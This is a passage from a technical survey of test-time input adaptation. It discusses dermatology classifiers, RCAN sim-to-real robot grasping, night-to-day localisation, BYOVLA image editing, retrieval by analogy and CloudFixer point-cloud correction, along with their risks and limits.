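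The much larger gains on Dermnet-C are harder to explain. At the highest severity, accuracy rose by 10 to 13 points on 13 of the 14 types of damage, including noise, blur and brightness. On brightness, DDA lowered accuracy from 20.9% to 16.2%, while the new method raised it to 31.0%. If the adapted images were the same here too, the selection rule alone added almost 15 points, compared with less than one on ISIC2019-C. This result needs to be reproduced before anyone relies on it.

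Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of clinical benefit, because it counts a melanoma mistaken for a harmless mole the same as the opposite error. A generator trained mostly on moles might smooth the irregular border of a melanoma, much as CycleGAN removed tumours from brain scans. The confidence rule would offer little protection, because the classifier tends to be confident when an image looks like a typical mole. A clinical test should therefore report how many melanomas the classifier finds with and without adaptation, using images from a different clinic or camera.

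### Making real images look simulated

Simulation lets a robot practise without wearing out hardware, but a policy trained on simulated images often fails with a real camera. James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, dealt with this by translating the camera images into a simulated style. The source domain of their method, RCAN, is a "canonical" simulation with plain colours and fixed lighting. They trained its generator without any real images:

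1. Freeze the simulated scene at each moment of the robot's practice.
2. Render it with random lighting and with textures drawn from more than 5,000 images.
3. Render the same scene in the canonical style.
4. Train the generator to turn the random version $x_s$ into the canonical version $x_c$.

The generator also predicts a map of the objects, $m_c$, and the depth of each pixel, $d_c$. Its main loss is

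$$\mathbb E\big[\lambda_x\,\ell_x(G_x(x_s),x_c)+\lambda_m\,\ell_m(G_m(x_s),m_c)+\lambda_d\,\ell_d(G_d(x_s),d_c)\big],$$

where each $\ell$ measures the difference from the correct output and each $\lambda$ sets its weight. An adversarial loss keeps the images sharp.

The hope is that the generator will handle a real image like one more random variation. RCAN avoids CycleGAN's ambiguity because its training images come in exact pairs, so a generator that moved or swapped objects would get a high loss. But this check exists only in simulation, so it can't guarantee that RCAN will translate a real scene correctly.

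The policy receives both the adapted and the original image, so it computes $f(G(x),x)$ instead of $f(G(x))$. James and colleagues tested it on several robot arms, each of which made 102 attempts to grasp objects not seen in training. The table shows the success rates in percent, first for the policy trained without real grasps and then after fine-tuning on them.

| Training in simulation | No real grasps | 5,000 real grasps | 28,000 real grasps |
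|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical images only | 21 | 30 | – |
| Random textures and lighting | 33–37 | 77–85 | 92 |
| RCAN | 70 | 91 | 94 |

RCAN's success rate was nearly double that of the usual alternative, which trains the policy directly on randomised images. This is among the clearest successes of input adaptation, because it was measured by whether the robot picked up the object. The advantage shrinks quickly with real practice, to two percentage points after 28,000 grasps. For comparison, a policy trained on 580,000 real grasps scored 87%, and 96% after another 28,000.

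The main failure was that the robot seldom tried again after a missed grasp. A good policy retries when the gripper is empty, but RCAN sometimes left artefacts around the gripper that resembled a small object. The robot regained this ability after 5,000 real grasps, which James and colleagues believe is because the policy could also draw on the original image. Passing both the original and the generated image to the policy is therefore a useful safeguard, but the policy needs some real practice to learn when to rely on each one.

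### Finding a location at night

A robot can estimate its position by finding the most similar picture in a collection of images with known locations. This often fails at night if the collection's images were taken during the day. In *Night-to-Day Image Translation for Retrieval-based Localization*, Anoosheh, Sattler and colleagues (2018) translate the night image into a daytime one before the search. They report an improvement of more than 250% over the best earlier methods on several standard measures, but this relative figure doesn't show how often the estimated position was right.

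Their generator, ToDayGAN, builds on CycleGAN, so it needs night images for training. The most useful idea is to train the generator for the task. The search compares images by the direction and strength of local changes in brightness, so Anoosheh and colleagues added a network that checks whether these changes, not just the colours and textures, look like those in real daytime images. This addresses the concern that an image can look right and still lack what the task model needs, but it doesn't ensure that the added details belong to the right street.

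*Improving Nighttime Retrieval-Based Localization* (2018) instead uses a search method that handles day and night images directly and needs no extra computation in use. For anyone who wants generated images, the paper suggests making night images from daytime ones for training, which should be much easier than the reverse. That seems right, because darkening a street image mostly removes information, while brightening one requires the generator to guess what was in the dark. The drawback, as Jadon and colleagues pointed out, is that the designers must know in advance which condition to prepare for, in this case night.

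### Removing distractions from a robot's view

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Unfamiliar objects or backgrounds can disrupt these models even when irrelevant to the task. Hancock and colleagues (2024) developed BYOVLA, a method that edits the camera images while the robot is working. It finds regions that are irrelevant to the instruction but affect the model's actions, then removes the object or changes the background colour. They report that distractions lowered success rates by up to 40%, and that the edits restored almost normal performance without access to the model's weights.

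Editing only these regions should preserve the target object better than redrawing the whole image. But removing objects that seem irrelevant is risky for a robot. If the robot is told to pick up a cup, a wine glass beside it may seem irrelevant, but the arm still has to avoid it. If the editor removes the glass from the image, the policy can't plan around it. A separate collision check that uses the original image would reduce this risk.

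### Retrieving a familiar observation

Instead of generating a familiar image, a robot can look for one in its training data. Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy (2025), in *Adapting by Analogy*, use the example of a robot that has learned to put pens in a cup and now has to handle a pencil. Their method works as follows:

1. Compare the current observation with the training data. If it is familiar, act as usual.
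2. Otherwise, ask a person which objects correspond, for example "match pencils with pens".
3. From each training demonstration, take the moment when the robot's arm was in the most similar position.
4. Rank these observations by how well the matching objects overlap in the image. The score is the sum of their IoU values.
5. If the best matches lead to clearly different actions, ask the person for a more precise description.
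6. Average the policy's internal features for the best matches, and let the policy act on the average.

The policy never receives the pencil's image. Because the retrieved observations are real, they contain no generated artefacts, and the policy does not have to be adapted to synthetic images. A person can also check which scenes the robot is using. The averaged features are a small exception, since they may not correspond to any real scene.

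The main disadvantage of retrieval is that it is less precise than generation. Suppose the training data contain 100 demonstrations, each with a pen placed at random on a table 40 centimetres square. The pen nearest to the pencil's position will be about 2 centimetres away on average, which is enough to miss a thin object. Halving that distance would take four times as many demonstrations, and matching the pencil's angle as well would take even more. A generator could change the pencil's appearance without moving it. In the feature-projection experiments by Pandey and colleagues, the nearest real examples also helped much less than generated features.

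Averaging several matches may reduce the error. Gupta and colleagues report that even a few descriptions from a person significantly improved a real robot arm's performance with unfamiliar objects. They assume that the layout of the scene stays the same and only the objects and background colour change. The method also needs access to the training data and a person to answer questions, so it falls outside the usual definition of test-time adaptation.

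### Time, motion and several cameras

Delay matters more for a robot than for a classifier because the scene can change while the robot waits for its adapted image. RCAN's generator makes only one network pass per image, whereas a diffusion model or a general editor usually needs several. At 0.4 seconds per edit, the fastest time reported for TTM, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second would travel 10 centimetres before the edited image was ready.

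A robot can gain time by planning several movements at once. The policy in *Adapting by Analogy* predicts 16 steps from each observation, so the robot can carry out one plan while it prepares the next. However, it responds more slowly if somebody moves the cup in the meantime.

Consecutive images must also be consistent. Suppose an editor redraws each frame separately and misplaces a stationary cup by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. At 10 frames per second, the cup's apparent speed would have a standard deviation of about 28 pixels per second. A policy that uses several recent frames could then act as if the cup were moving. Reusing the same random noise for every frame may help, but it doesn't guarantee stable details when the camera moves.

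When a robot has several cameras, the adapted images must also be consistent with each other. The robot in *Adapting by Analogy* has one camera on its wrist and another overlooking the table. If an image editor erased an object from only one view, the two images would show different scenes, even though each might look realistic. Retrieval avoids this problem when both views come from the same moment of a demonstration.

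### Moving points instead of redrawing them

Depth cameras and laser scanners often produce a point cloud, a list of positions in space without a regular grid of pixels. Editors made for photographs can't process such a list directly. CloudFixer, which Shim, Kim and Yang introduced in 2024, therefore uses a diffusion model trained on source point clouds. It doesn't generate a new object. It moves the measured points and rotates the whole cloud, so that each point $p_i$ becomes

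$$p_i'=R\,(p_i+\delta_i),$$

where $\delta_i$ is that point's own displacement and $R$ is a rotation shared by all points.

To choose these values, CloudFixer adds noise to the transformed cloud, uses the diffusion model to estimate the clean shape, and adjusts the displacements and rotation to bring the cloud closer to that estimate. A penalty discourages large displacements. The method skips the full chain of denoising steps and the compute-intensive calculation of gradients through the diffusion model. Shim and colleagues report that it outperformed the other test-time methods they compared, on both artificial damage and natural shifts between datasets.

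The restriction suits damage with a geometric cause. Small displacements can correct sensor noise, and a rotation can turn a tilted chair upright without changing its shape. The penalty is essential because freely moving points could form any object. Missing parts remain difficult. If a table hides two legs of a chair, CloudFixer has no measured points for them and can only move points from elsewhere. It is therefore less likely than an unrestricted generator to invent a leg, but also less able to restore a real one.
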